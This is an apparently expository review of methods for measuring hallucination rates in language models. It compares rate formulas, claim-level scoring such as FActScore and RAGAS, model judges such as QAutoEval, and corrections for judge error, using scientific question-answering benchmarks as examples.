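HR1 compares the number of matches with the length of the longer list. HR2 is the share of errors among all the distinct names across the two lists. HR3 is the harmonic mean of the share of names in the model's list that are invented and the share of names in the real list that the model's list omits, so it is high only when both shares are high.

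If a paper has four authors and a model names three people, two of them correctly, then *M* = 2, *H* = 1 and *U* = 2, so HR1 is 50%, HR2 is 60% and HR3 is 40%. Only one of the three names is invented, so the hallucination rate in the ordinary sense would be 33%. If the model had given only the two correct names, HR1 and HR2 would both be 50% even though it had invented nobody, and HR3 would be zero.

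In practice, the three rates were almost interchangeable for comparisons. Their correlations were at least 0.98, and all three showed fewer errors for papers with more citations. The researchers also calculated the share of invented names and the share of missing names separately. These differed by only 0.7 percentage points on average, which suggests that the models usually gave about as many names as the paper had authors. When the lists have the same length, each invented name takes the place of a real one, so all the rates rise and fall together.

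The rates still differ in size. Zhong and colleagues use HR2 as their main measure and report rates above 98% for rarely cited papers and below 37% for highly cited ones. If a model lists four names for a four-author paper and gets two wrong, HR2 is 67%, because the two invented names and the two missing ones all count as errors. The other two rates are 50%. An HR2 of 37% on a single paper would correspond to about 23% of the names being wrong. The choice of formula therefore hardly affects the conclusion that models do worse on rarely cited papers, but it greatly affects what the 37% means on its own.

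### When the ratio changes the conclusion

If several models decline the same share of questions, the rates over all, attempted and missed questions rank them the same way, because each rate rises with the number of wrong answers. If none of them ever declines, the rates over all and attempted questions are identical, and the rate over missed questions is 100% for every model that makes a mistake. Partial answers complicate this slightly. Models often decline different shares of questions, and their order can then depend on which rate is used. Rates for older models that attempted nearly every question may therefore be safely compared with each other, but not with those of a newer model that declines more often.

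The problem also arises outside closed-book tests. Magesh and colleagues tested several legal research tools, and two of them, Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI, had similar hallucination rates over all queries, about 17%. Leaving out refusals and uncited answers raises the rate to about 21% for Lexis+ AI and more than 42% for Ask Practical Law AI. These higher rates are the relevant ones for a lawyer who acts only on complete answers with citations, and by this measure Ask Practical Law AI looks about twice as risky as Lexis+ AI.

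The rate over attempted questions also suits someone building a dataset from papers, because it equals the share of wrong answers left in the dataset once they have deleted the refusals. A developer training a model to admit ignorance will learn more from the rate over missed questions, provided that accuracy appears next to it. A laboratory that sends a model a fixed list of questions and has to correct every wrong answer can use the rate over all questions to estimate that work.

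Readers can convert between the three ratios if the study reports two more numbers, such as accuracy and the share of questions declined. Without them, the published rate only sets an upper limit on the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly. A rate of 10% over attempted questions could mean that the model answered 10% of all questions wrongly if it attempted every question, or 1% if it declined nine in ten. With a rate of 75% over missed questions, that share could be anywhere from almost zero to 75%.

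## Scoring answers against passages and cited papers

To report a claim-level rate, an evaluator has to decide whether a source supports each statement in an answer. Most methods follow the same four steps:

1. Split the answer into short statements that each make one claim.
2. Search the source for the passages most relevant to each claim.
3. Decide whether those passages support the claim.
4. Divide the number of supported claims by the total number of claims.

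Language models usually split the answers into claims and check each one, and their mistakes affect the score. People are slow at this work. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) report in *HalluHard* that two postgraduate students took around ten hours to extract and check about 120 claims from ten answers to research questions.

### Four claims about a crystal

In the invented paper, chemists grew porous crystals in dimethylformamide at 100 °C for 24 hours. Suppose someone asks how they made the crystals. A model answers that the crystals grew in dimethylformamide at 100 °C for 48 hours, and adds that the solvent freezes at about −60 °C.

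| Claim | What the paper gives | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| The solvent was dimethylformamide | Dimethylformamide | Yes |
| The temperature was 100 °C | 100 °C | Yes |
| The crystals grew for 48 hours | 24 hours | No |
| The solvent freezes at about −60 °C | Nothing | No |

The paper supports two of the four claims, so the score is 50% and the claim-level hallucination rate is also 50%. The other two claims, the false growth time and the true freezing point, lower the score equally.

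This procedure became common with FActScore, a method from 2023 for checking model-written biographies against Wikipedia, as Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, recount. For an answer with *n* claims, the basic score is:

FActScore = (claims that the chosen knowledge source supports) / *n*

RAGAS, a set of automatic scores for systems that retrieve passages before answering, includes a similar measure called faithfulness:

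Faithfulness = (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ) / *n*

Here *f*ᵢ is 1 if the retrieved passages directly support statement *i*, and 0 otherwise. Faithfulness is calculated in the same way as FActScore, but the evaluator checks statements against the passages the system retrieved instead of a knowledge source chosen in advance. If the evaluator added a chemistry handbook to the knowledge source, the example's FActScore would rise to 75%, but its faithfulness to the paper would stay at 50%.

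The score also depends on how the answer is split. If the program kept "at 100 °C for 48 hours" as a single claim, the paper would support one claim out of three (33%). If it instead separated the temperature from the time, and also extracted the trivial claims that chemists grew the crystals and that they used a solvent, the paper would support four out of six (67%). Scores from programs that split text differently are not comparable.

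In *Structured domain knowledge enables trustworthy materials science question-answering with large language models*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked a model how a catalyst's core–shell structure, in which one material encloses another, affects its behaviour. The answer had a faithfulness of 0.71, the score that five supported statements out of seven would give. Lee and colleagues explain that the model added some interpretations of its own. A chemist might accept some of these as reasonable inferences from the passage. Maynez and colleagues would have exempted such inferences, but the word "directly" in the RAGAS rule seems to exclude them.

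A model can get a perfect score by making one safe claim, so evaluators often adjust for length. If an answer has *n* claims and *n* is less than γ, the FActScore program multiplies its score by *e*^(1 − γ/*n*). Abu Ahmad and colleagues set γ to 10, which reduces the 50% in the example to 11%. The adjustment makes sense for answers of about a page, but it penalizes short ones too heavily. "100 °C" is a complete and correct answer to a question about the growth temperature, yet its adjusted score would be about 0.01%. Evaluators of question-answer pairs like those in RetChemQA should use the unadjusted ratio.

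### Counting shared words

Counting the words that an answer shares with a reference answer takes less effort. BLEU, from machine translation, measures how many of the answer's words and short phrases occur in the reference. ROUGE, from summarisation, measures how much of the reference the answer reproduces, and METEOR can also match word stems and synonyms. None of them gives extra weight to the words that determine the chemical meaning.

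*How to Detect and Defeat Molecular Mirage* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) gives an example about a compound that can react with nucleophiles and bases because it contains ketone and lactone groups. The model's answer has the same sentence structure but describes reactivity towards "aromaticity and methoxy" due to "solubility and reactivity groups". This is nonsense, yet it scores between 92% and 94% on the three measures. Another answer gives the chemical terms "pentahydroxy" and "benzoate" as the names of two plants, and scores between 79% and 88%.

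Those scores seem too high even for word counting. In the first example, 14 of the 18 words match, or 78%, so the researchers' programs may have split the text differently. Even 78% is far too high for an answer that gets every chemical term wrong.

Li and colleagues propose a score called Mol-Hallu, which gives more weight to scientific terms. A program finds these terms with a database of 97,219 chemical entities and credits the ones that appear in the reference answer or in a description of the molecule. It then combines the precision of the scientific terms (*P*ₑ) with the precision of the remaining words (*P*₀):

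- γ = 1 − √(wrong terms / all terms)
- *P* = γ*P*₀ + (1 − γ)*P*ₑ
- Mol-Hallu = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

*R* measures how much of the reference answer the model reproduced. This γ is unrelated to the γ in FActScore. As the share of wrong terms grows, ordinary words count for less. The two wrong answers score 66% and 43%, which is better than the word-overlap scores but still lenient. If the program had recognised all four terms in the first answer as wrong, γ would be 0 and the score close to zero. The program presumably missed some of them or found them in the molecule's description. Li and colleagues call a model's average score its hallucination rate, although a higher score means fewer errors.

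Two selected answers can't show how often word overlap misleads, but the scores for whole models offer some further evidence. MolT5-small and MolT5-base, two models trained on molecules, differ by less than one point on BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR, but their Mol-Hallu scores are 59.0% and 44.7%. Either the older measures fail to detect a large difference or Mol-Hallu is unstable. MolT5-base's lower score is hard to explain by size, since the still larger MolT5-large scores 60.1%.

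Mol-Hallu would also be a poor choice for scoring answers about synthesis conditions. Its database covers molecular structures, properties, uses and natural sources, so a wrong temperature probably wouldn't count as a wrong term.

### A stored paragraph, a survey or the web

An evaluator can remove the search step by storing the right passage with each question. In *Quantifying Hallucinations in Large Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write 5,543 question-answer pairs, each from a single paragraph of a public-domain textbook. Medically trained annotators read every pair next to its paragraph and could flag factual errors or obvious hallucinations.

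They found hallucinations in 1,090 pairs, or 19.7%. They also gave 98.8% of the pairs the top mark for relevance to general practice. Colelough and colleagues call this mark plausibility and conclude that the output almost always looks plausible. But a pair can be relevant and still contain an error that any doctor would notice, so the mark is weak evidence that the wrong answers are convincing.

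Colelough and colleagues define hallucination broadly, including false, irrelevant and inaccurate content as well as failures to follow instructions, because they consider it worse to miss a harmful answer than to count too many. The 19.7% figure is therefore not the share of answers unsupported by their source paragraphs.

The rate also depends on the type of question. The annotators raised 1,102 flags, so the 1,090 hallucinations are probably all the flagged pairs, with a few flagged twice. If so, about 43% of the list questions and 32% of the multiple-choice questions were faulty, compared with 10–13% of each of the other five types. Without lists and multiple choice, the overall rate would be about 12%. Some of the flagged multiple-choice pairs may have had a correct answer but a badly written wrong option.

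Stored paragraphs are less useful when a model writes freely about a subject, because no single paragraph covers everything the model might mention. Abu Ahmad and colleagues faced this problem with SciFactCheck, a set of 2,500 prompts about scientific concepts in five broad fields. They had 18 models write a 200-word paragraph about each concept and then list references. They looked for three types of error: unverifiable claims, which trustworthy sources don't support; overclaims, which exaggerate the scope or certainty of a finding; and false attributions, such as citations of papers that don't exist.

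Two scores measured unverifiable claims, each against different evidence. The first compares the claims with the full text of a single source, usually a highly cited survey paper on the concept. The second, VeriScore, uses Google search results. The two scores were only weakly correlated (*r* = 0.22), even though they rated the same paragraphs. By the first score, roughly a third or more of each model's claims lacked support. Many of those claims are probably true, since one survey can't contain every fact about its subject.

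### Models tuned on scientific papers

Abu Ahmad and colleagues used SciFactCheck to test whether further training on scientific text makes a model more reliable. They compared each of seven science-tuned models with the general model it was built from. Higher scores are better in both halves of the table.

| General model → science-tuned model | Support in the survey | Citation score |
|---|---|---|
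| Tulu 2 7B → SciTulu 7B | 0.627 → 0.632 | 0.059 → 0.013 |
| Tulu 2 70B → SciTulu 70B | 0.656 → 0.655 | 0.300 → 0.177 |
| Llama 3.1 8B → OpenScholar 8B | 0.650 → 0.628 | 0.400 → 0.327 |
| Qwen2.5 7B → SciLitLLM1.5 7B | 0.652 → 0.598 | 0.250 → 0.212 |
| Qwen2.5 14B → SciLitLLM1.5 14B | 0.667 → 0.604 | 0.323 → 0.278 |
| Qwen3 8B → S1-Base 8B | 0.671 → 0.605 | 0.274 → 0.164 |
| Qwen3 32B → S1-Base 32B | 0.660 → 0.608 | 0.373 → 0.231 |

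The citation score fell in all seven pairs. Support fell by five to seven points in the four pairs built on Qwen models but hardly changed in the two SciTulu pairs. OpenScholar did worse than its general model when checked against the survey but better against the web (0.629 versus 0.604). The evidence that science tuning increases false citations is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it increases unsupported claims.

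The result for overclaims is weaker still. Abu Ahmad and colleagues had no direct measure of overclaiming, so they scored how confident the wording sounded on a scale from 1 to 6. The median was 4.87 for science-tuned models and 4.84 for general ones. The difference is statistically significant because each group contains thousands of paragraphs, but it is too small for a reader to notice. Confident wording is also appropriate when the evidence is strong, and the researchers acknowledge that nobody has fully established whether their measure captures overclaiming.

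All the models wrote from memory, so these results don't show how science tuning affects answers from a paper in the prompt.

### Real papers, invented contents

The citation score in SciFactCheck depends on whether the cited works exist. A program looks up each reference in Crossref, a register of scholarly publications. If *v* of a model's *n* references are real, the score is:

- Precision: *P* = *v* / *n*
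- Recall: *R* = *v* / 5, or 1 if *v* is more than 5
- Citation score = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

The 5 is the median number of references across all models and prompts. A model that gives two references, both real, scores 57%. One that gives ten, six of them invented, scores 53%. The scores are close because the formula also rewards quantity, so a score can't be converted into a share of invented references.

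A real reference may also be irrelevant. Abu Ahmad and colleagues manually checked 115 references from two models and confirmed that 35 existed. Ten of those 35, all in the arts and humanities, were unrelated to the concept.

Fan and colleagues also check what the cited work contains. Their benchmark, HalluHard, has 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research papers and programming. The questions about research papers come from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023, half of them rarely cited. The model being tested has to include references in its answer. Another model then asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three answers.

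For each claim, a model judge checks whether the reference is correct and whether the cited work supports the content. The claim counts as hallucinated if either check fails. In one example, a claim correctly cites the paper on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but says the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. Checking the reference alone would have missed this error, because the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

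The table shows how often each check failed on the research questions. The final column is the hallucination rate.

| Model | Web search | Wrong reference | Unsupported content | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |

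The content check showed that, with web search, neither model was fairly reliable and one was noticeably better than the other. An evaluator who checked only references would have missed both problems, because only 6–7% of each model's claims had a wrong reference.

Web search also made claims with a correct reference less likely to fail on content, especially for Claude. Without web search, 28.1% of GPT-5.2's claims had a wrong reference and another 47.2% failed only on content, which is 66% of the claims with a correct reference. With web search, this share fell to 49% for GPT-5.2 and from 74% to 24% for Claude. Fan and colleagues note that the models couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, which makes it hard to check details in research papers. They also found that Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT cited research papers more often. Part of Claude's advantage may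 therefore come from using sources that are easier to read, which would be little help to a scientist who wants the original paper.

The follow-up questions matter because a model's input then includes its own earlier answers. Hallucination rates rose over the conversation in the three subjects that required references, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers came up again later. A repeated citation is therefore not evidence that the citation is correct.

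HalluHard's rates are high partly because it counts a true claim with the wrong reference as hallucinated. It doesn't extract claims that have no reference, so a model could improve its rate by leaving doubtful statements uncited. The best overall result that Fan and colleagues report, 30%, averages claim-level rates for law, medicine and research with an answer-level rate for programming. Developers have released newer models since, so the study is now more useful for its comparison of error types than for its rates.

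The result also depends on how much of the cited work the judge reads. Some earlier methods relied on the short extracts that search engines display. Fan and colleagues point out that these can omit the table or footnote that supports a true claim, or contain an ambiguous phrase that seems to support a false one. Their judge downloads full texts, including PDFs, but selects only about 1,500 words of evidence. That is enough to check a temperature from a single recipe, but might not be enough to check the range 85–150 °C in the ZIF paper, which a reader has to assemble from many recipes.

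### Longer documents

When the whole document is in the prompt, as it was for RetChemQA, models may invent more as the text gets longer. Roig (2026) measured this in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* for 35 models with downloadable weights, using texts of 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 to 150,000 English words). Because the method starts from known facts, a program can score the answers without a human or model judge.

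With 32,000 tokens of context, the best model fabricated answers 1.19% of the time, and other leading models did so 5–7% of the time. Fabrication nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens and exceeded 10% for every model at 200,000. A typical article with a substantial supplement fits in 32,000 tokens, so someone asking about one paper should expect rates closer to those at that length. The rates at 200,000 tokens are closer to what someone who pastes in twenty papers should expect.

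Roig also found that models good at finding facts in a document may still make up facts, so an evaluator needs some unanswerable questions at each length.

A small test of newer models suggests that the problem has shrunk for some of them. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, used 204 questions to test whether models invent evidence for a measurement that a long document doesn't contain. An agent version of Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%. The test is a consultancy's own and covers only one kind of fabrication, so its scores can't be compared directly with Roig's.

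### Supported claims in bad answers

Even if the evaluator finds the right passage and judges every claim correctly, the score can still be misleading. Four examples use the invented paper, which misprints the solvent's boiling point as 135 °C instead of 153 °C.

| Question | Answer | Claims supported | What the score misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| At what temperature does the solvent boil? | 135 °C | 1 of 1 | The paper is wrong |
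| At what temperature does the solvent boil? | 153 °C | 0 of 1 | The answer is true |
| How long did the crystals grow? | They grew at 100 °C | 1 of 1 | This answers another question |
| How did the chemists grow the crystals? | In dimethylformamide at 100 °C | 2 of 2 | The answer leaves out the 24 hours |

A source can also become outdated, and an answer that repeats it will still be fully supported by it. Abu Ahmad and colleagues tried to avoid outdated evidence by limiting their web searches to pages from the past year, but some of the pages they found came from social media. A recent page isn't necessarily a better source than an older paper, and for a question about what a particular paper reports, the evaluator needs that paper, whatever its age.

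The low score for 153 °C correctly measures groundedness. To measure truth as well, the evaluator could check the claim against a second source and report both results.

Answers to the wrong question are especially likely in experimental science, where many papers describe nearly the same measurement. Lee and colleagues studied papers on catalysts for splitting water into hydrogen and oxygen. A catalyst's performance depends on its composition, how chemists made it, the acidity of the solution and the test procedure. Searching by similarity of meaning can return a paragraph that seems to match but reports results under different conditions. If a chemist asks how a catalyst performs in an alkaline solution, the system might retrieve a result for the same catalyst in acid. An answer that repeats that number without mentioning the acid could score 100% for faithfulness.

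To measure retrieval directly, Lee and colleagues wrote 202 questions that each described one paper, and asked the system for that paper's identifier. With GPT-4o and an ordinary search of the raw text, the system found the right paper for 43 questions (21.3%). Accuracy rose to 71.3% when they organised the literature into a database that records each material's ingredients, synthesis and performance separately. It rose to 85.6% when they also rewrote the questions to keep only the essential conditions and added a search for exact words.

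The study doesn't report how many of the original failures involved the wrong conditions, but another of its experiments suggests that much of the difficulty comes from confusing papers on the same subject. With Llama 3.3 and the improved system, accuracy was 92.1% when the database contained only the 123 papers that answered the questions. Adding about 2,200 other papers on water splitting reduced it to 75.7%, and adding 5,000 more on batteries reduced it only slightly further, to 75.2%.

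RAGAS separately scores whether the answer addresses the question. A model writes a question that the answer would fit, and a program compares the meaning of that question with the original. This would probably catch the answer about temperature in the table, since "How hot?" and "How long?" are different questions. It seems less likely to catch acid in place of alkali, because the two questions would differ by one word. Lee and colleagues also warn that RAGAS scores can't establish whether a numerical value is scientifically correct. Their best system had a faithfulness score of 0.66 on 202 descriptive questions. They use this score only to compare versions of the system.

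Omissions are the hardest of the four to fix within claim-by-claim scoring, because the ratio includes only claims the model made. Suppose a paper reports that a porous crystal captures a large amount of carbon dioxide but loses half its capacity after ten uses. An answer that gives only the first result would be fully supported but would badly mislead an engineer. A length adjustment doesn't help, because the model could lengthen its answer with supported details about the crystal's colour and shape.

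Colelough and colleagues asked eight models to list all the contraindications to the diabetes drug metformin, or conditions in which doctors should not prescribe it. Six models either left out real contraindications or added unsupported ones. To count omissions, an evaluator has to list everything a complete answer should contain before reading the model's reply, then report the share of that list the reply includes alongside the share of the reply's claims that the source supports.

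## Human experts and model judges as labellers

Calculating any of these rates requires judging whether each answer or claim is right. For RetChemQA, chemists did this by hand for about a tenth of the question-answer pairs. Rampal and colleagues found the work too slow to extend to the rest, so in 2025 they built QAutoEval, which uses language models to read a paper with its supplement and give each pair one of the four labels. They hope that such labels can eventually replace human feedback in training chemistry models. Models trained this way could learn any mistake that the judges make consistently.

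### Building QAutoEval

Rampal and colleagues first used a single prompt that defined true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The model miscounted the questions and mixed up the factual, reasoning and true-or-false types. They then split the work between GPT-4o mini, which searched the paper for relevant text, and GPT-4 Turbo, which applied the labels. This fixed the counting, but the question types were still mixed up. Adding a model to check each answer against the full paper didn't work reliably, and condensing the paper to its key facts beforehand made the results worse.

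Accuracy rose to about 80% when a program put the pairs in a table and a model pulled at least ten lines of the paper for each pair before labelling it. Asking the model to reconsider its labels also helped, so the researchers added GPT-4o as a reviewer, but it often changed right labels to wrong ones. They also trained GPT-4o further on the human labels, but nearly all of those were TP, and the retrained model labelled most pairs TP. The researchers were trying to avoid checking the remaining 90,000 or so pairs by hand, but they would have had to do so to find enough examples of the other three labels.

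In the design they kept, four models vote: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained for reasoning. The o1-preview vote has the most weight, but only enough to break a tie between two TP votes and two FP votes.

### Eleven right out of twenty

The four-model vote matched the human labels for about 98% of pairs from 50 random papers. Almost all of those pairs were TP, so Rampal and colleagues also tested the vote on the paper with 11 TP and 9 TN pairs. The vote was TP for all 20, so it was right for only 55% of them. Of the nine TN pairs, o1-preview had labelled six correctly, but the other three models outvoted it. The researchers conclude that evaluators should never depend on a single judge. But voting helps when judges make different mistakes, and here three of the four made the same mistake of missing every TN pair.

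The researchers first tried to fix the prompt by hand. Warnings about vague answers and words like "always" and "best" produced a few TN labels. An instruction not to use general chemistry knowledge and a second prompt for rechecking the labels both made almost no difference. The researchers then gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the prompt and a list of common labelling mistakes, explained why each was wrong, and had it write a better version. With Claude's prompt, the vote came close to the human labels for this paper.

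Claude's later revisions added a rule that a TP pair must appear in the paper word for word or with minimal paraphrasing. A judge that followed this rule literally would reject correct multi-hop answers that the paper does not state explicitly, such as 85–150 °C for the ZIFs. Under another rule, judges were to separate TN from FN by checking the answer against general scientific principles. That check makes sense only if a true answer from outside the paper can count as TN, which is further evidence that the human labellers used the broad definition.

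The researchers then refined the prompt on the seven papers they had picked for their many non-TP pairs, and chose the ninth version. Those papers have no FN pairs (invented questions with wrong answers), so the researchers tuned the prompt without examples of what is arguably the worst kind of pair to leave in a dataset. In the 252 papers used for the final test, 121 of the 282 non-TP pairs are FN.

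### 94.5% for labelling everything TP

In the final test, QAutoEval agreed with the human labels for 97–98% of pairs. But 4,861 of the 5,143 pairs are TP, so a judge that labelled every pair TP would reach 94.5% agreement while reporting a hallucination rate of zero.

The catch rate, which is the share of pairs with a given true label that the judge labels correctly, shows this problem. A judge that labels every pair TP has a catch rate of 100% for TP pairs and 0% for the rest. Rampal and colleagues report both rates for a test in which each model took a turn as the tie-breaker.

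| Tie-breaker | Accuracy, single-hop | Non-TP catch rate, single-hop | Accuracy, multi-hop | Non-TP catch rate, multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 34.2% | 98.3% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93.6% | 30.3% | 98.3% | 30.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.2% | 38.3% | 98.3% | 28.6% |
| o1-preview | 94.0% | 35.5% | 98.4% | 38.1% |

All four judges had a catch rate of about 99% for TP pairs, but they mislabelled roughly two-thirds of the pairs with something wrong (non-TP pairs). The researchers chose o1-preview as the tie-breaker because it had the highest average catch rate for non-TP pairs. Accuracy was almost the same for all four judges, so it would have been little help in choosing between them.

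The higher accuracy on multi-hop pairs doesn't mean the judges were better at labelling them. If *s* is the share of TP pairs, accuracy is *s* times the TP catch rate plus (1 − *s*) times the non-TP catch rate. Solving for *s* gives about 92% for the single-hop pairs and 98.2% for the multi-hop pairs. The accuracy from labelling every pair TP would have matched these percentages. The four models together improved on that by about two points on the single-hop pairs and by less than 0.2 points on the multi-hop pairs.

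Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend scoring judges by balanced accuracy, the average of the two catch rates. By that measure, labelling everything TP scores 50%, and the vote with o1-preview as tie-breaker scores 67% on single-hop pairs. They give an example of two judges looking for rule violations in 1,000 replies, of which 83 contain one. The first judge catches 76% of the violations and the second 57%. The second judge has higher accuracy (90% against 85%), but the first has higher balanced accuracy (81% against 75%). The first is better for comparing how often two models break the rules, which is Collot and colleagues' aim. But it wrongly flags 133 acceptable replies, against 69 for the second, so someone who planned to delete every flagged reply might still prefer the second.

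For the final version of QAutoEval, Rampal and colleagues show the catch rates only in a bar chart. They describe the non-TP rates as lower than the TP rates but much better than at the start. The accuracy on the 252 papers sets a lower limit on the non-TP catch rate. Even if the judges labelled every TP pair correctly, they must have caught 45% of the non-TP pairs to reach 97% accuracy, or 64% to reach 98%. If they caught 99.2% of the TP pairs, as in the tie-breaker test, these minimums rise to 58% and 77%. The final version was therefore probably better than the ones in the table, but it still missed somewhere between a quarter and a half of the faulty pairs.

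The researchers also report accuracies of about 90% for single-hop and 98% for multi-hop pairs from other areas of chemistry, such as batteries and catalysis. Without the share of TP pairs in those sets, a reader can't tell whether the judges were more accurate than labelling every pair TP would have been.

### Checking the people

All these scores treat the human labels as correct. Rampal and colleagues tested this assumption by reviewing the 45 disagreements between QAutoEval and the human labellers on 523 multi-hop pairs. QAutoEval was right in 30, the humans in 11 and neither in 4.

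The human labels were therefore wrong for at least 34 of the 523 pairs (6.5%). That is more than the 5.5% hallucination rate measured for multi-hop pairs with labels of this kind. The true error rate could be higher, because the review didn't cover pairs that the humans and the agent had mislabelled in the same way. The hallucination rate may be off by less, because confusing TP with FP doesn't change it and mistakes in opposite directions cancel out. By the same count, the agent was wrong for at least 15 pairs (2.9%), which would make it more reliable than the human labellers.

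This result warrants caution because the team that built the agent also ran the review, and they describe no step to hide which label came from the agent. The numbers are also hard to reconcile with the tie-breaker test. Having 45 disagreements in 523 pairs means 91.4% agreement, not 98%. The researchers describe the 45 as an average over three runs. If 45 were instead the total for all three runs, agreement would be 97.1% and the human labels would be wrong for at least 2.2% of pairs, well below the hallucination rate.

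They also reviewed 20–30 of the single-hop papers where agreement was above 90% and attributed the discrepancies to human mistakes. This evidence is weaker because the review left out the papers where the judges and the people disagreed most.

Experts also disagree with each other about whether a source supports a claim. In *Overview of the SciHal25 Shared Task on Hallucination Detection for Scientific Content*, Li, Palfi and colleagues (2025) collected 4,592 claims from the answers of Scopus AI, Elsevier's research assistant. To get enough errors of each type, they had a model insert mistakes into 65% of the claims. An expert then labelled each claim as supported by the cited abstracts, contradicted by them or unverifiable. When this label differed from a model's, a second expert also labelled the claim, and a third chose the final label.

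On these harder claims, which make up about half of the dataset, the first two experts agreed only 55% of the time. Their kappa was 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the 611 claims that the second expert labelled unverifiable, the first had labelled 254 supported and 234 unverifiable. With eight labels instead of three, agreement fell to 44%.

The best system in the competition scored 0.62 out of 1 with three labels and 0.47 with eight, on a measure that averages performance across the labels, weighted by their frequency. These scores probably understate the systems' performance on ordinary claims, because Li and colleagues drew the test claims from those on which the first expert and the model had disagreed. Labelling took an average of seven minutes per claim. At that speed, one expert would need 600 hours to label the 5,143 pairs in the QAutoEval test.

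### Ready-made detectors and research papers

Evaluators can also use small models trained to detect hallucinations in general. In *Confabulations from ACL Publications (CAP)*, Sinha, Gamba and colleagues (2025) tried six such detectors on answers about research papers. Annotators wrote 900 questions in nine languages about award-winning papers on language technology. Sixteen models answered the questions from each paper's title, author names and sometimes its abstract, and the annotators marked which answers contained factual mistakes. Only one person labelled most answers, so errors like those in the RetChemQA labels could have gone unnoticed.

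Each detector was scored with macro-F1, which averages its performance on hallucinated answers and its performance on sound ones, so a detector can't score well by ignoring either group. Overall scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect, and most were no better than guessing.

The length of the papers may explain part of the difficulty. The detectors read each paper in pieces and used the highest hallucination score from any piece as the result. An answer that one passage fully supports could therefore fail because another passage doesn't mention it. Sinha and colleagues tested this on some of the English questions by giving three detectors only the relevant section. One improved by 0.12, another by 0.02, and the third got slightly worse, so the papers' length doesn't fully explain the low scores.

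Larger models did much better on the same data. *SHROOM-CAP* (Sinha, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in which the best English entry, which used GPT-5-mini with passages retrieved from the literature, scored 0.92. Calling every English answer false would have scored 0.467, more than four of the six ready-made detectors scored. In Bengali, Gujarati, Malayalam and Telugu, for which the teams had no training data, the best scores were only 0.64–0.72.

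The near-chance results therefore apply to those particular detectors, not to every model judge. But even a score of 0.92 is weak evidence of how well the same judge would do on RetChemQA. Most of the English answers in the competition were false, while only about one pair in twenty in the 252 papers has something wrong with it. A judge that does well when most answers are bad can still miss the occasional bad answer among good ones.

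### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

An evaluator who knows how often a judge is wrong can correct the error rate the judge produces. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the usual formula for this in 1978, to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The formula uses the judge's sensitivity (the share of true errors it flags) and specificity (the share of sound pairs it passes). If "error" means any non-TP pair, these are roughly the non-TP and TP catch rates.

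Suppose a share θ of the pairs are errors. The judge flags some of them, and also some sound pairs, so the share it flags is:

*p* = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way for model judges:

θ = (*p* + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

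As an illustration, take the single-hop catch rates with o1-preview as the tie-breaker, 0.355 and 0.992, and apply them to the 252 papers. In that set 282 of the 5,143 pairs are errors, or 5.5%. (The multi-hop hallucination rate is also 5.5%, but this is a coincidence.)

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 182 | 282 |
| Sound pairs | 39 | 4,822 | 4,861 |
| All pairs | 139 | 5,004 | 5,143 |

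The judge would report an error share of 139 / 5,143, or 2.7%, about half the true figure. The correction recovers it:

(0.027 + 0.992 − 1) / (0.355 + 0.992 − 1) = 0.019 / 0.347 = 5.5%

This corrects the rate but not the dataset, because it doesn't show which of the 5,004 passed pairs contain the 182 missed errors. Deleting every pair the judge flagged would lower the error share only from 5.5% to 3.6%, and would also remove 39 sound pairs. The example may also be too pessimistic, because Rampal and colleagues count an error as caught only if the judge gives the exact label. A judge that labels a TN pair FP has flagged a problem, but this doesn't count towards its catch rate.

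The denominator, 0.347, is known as Youden's *J*. Collot and colleagues show that a judge multiplies the true difference between two models by *J*, so a gap of 10 points would appear as 3.5 points here. Dividing by such a small number also magnifies any error in the other figures. The reported 2.7% would correct to 2.1% if the judge's specificity were 0.98, and to 7.6% if it were 1.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the resulting uncertainty. If the judge labels *n* pairs, and people have also labelled *m*₀ sound pairs and *m*₁ errors to measure its catch rates, the variance of the corrected share is approximately:

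[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × *b*(1 − *b*)/*m*₀ + θ² × *a*(1 − *a*)/*m*₁] / *J*²

Here *a* is the sensitivity and *b* the specificity. Suppose people label 500 pairs, of which 5.5% are errors, and the judge labels all 5,143. The corrected estimate is then 5.5%, with a 95% margin of error of about 3.8 points. Counting only the errors in the 500 human-labelled pairs would give a margin of about 2 points, so using the judge would make the estimate less precise.

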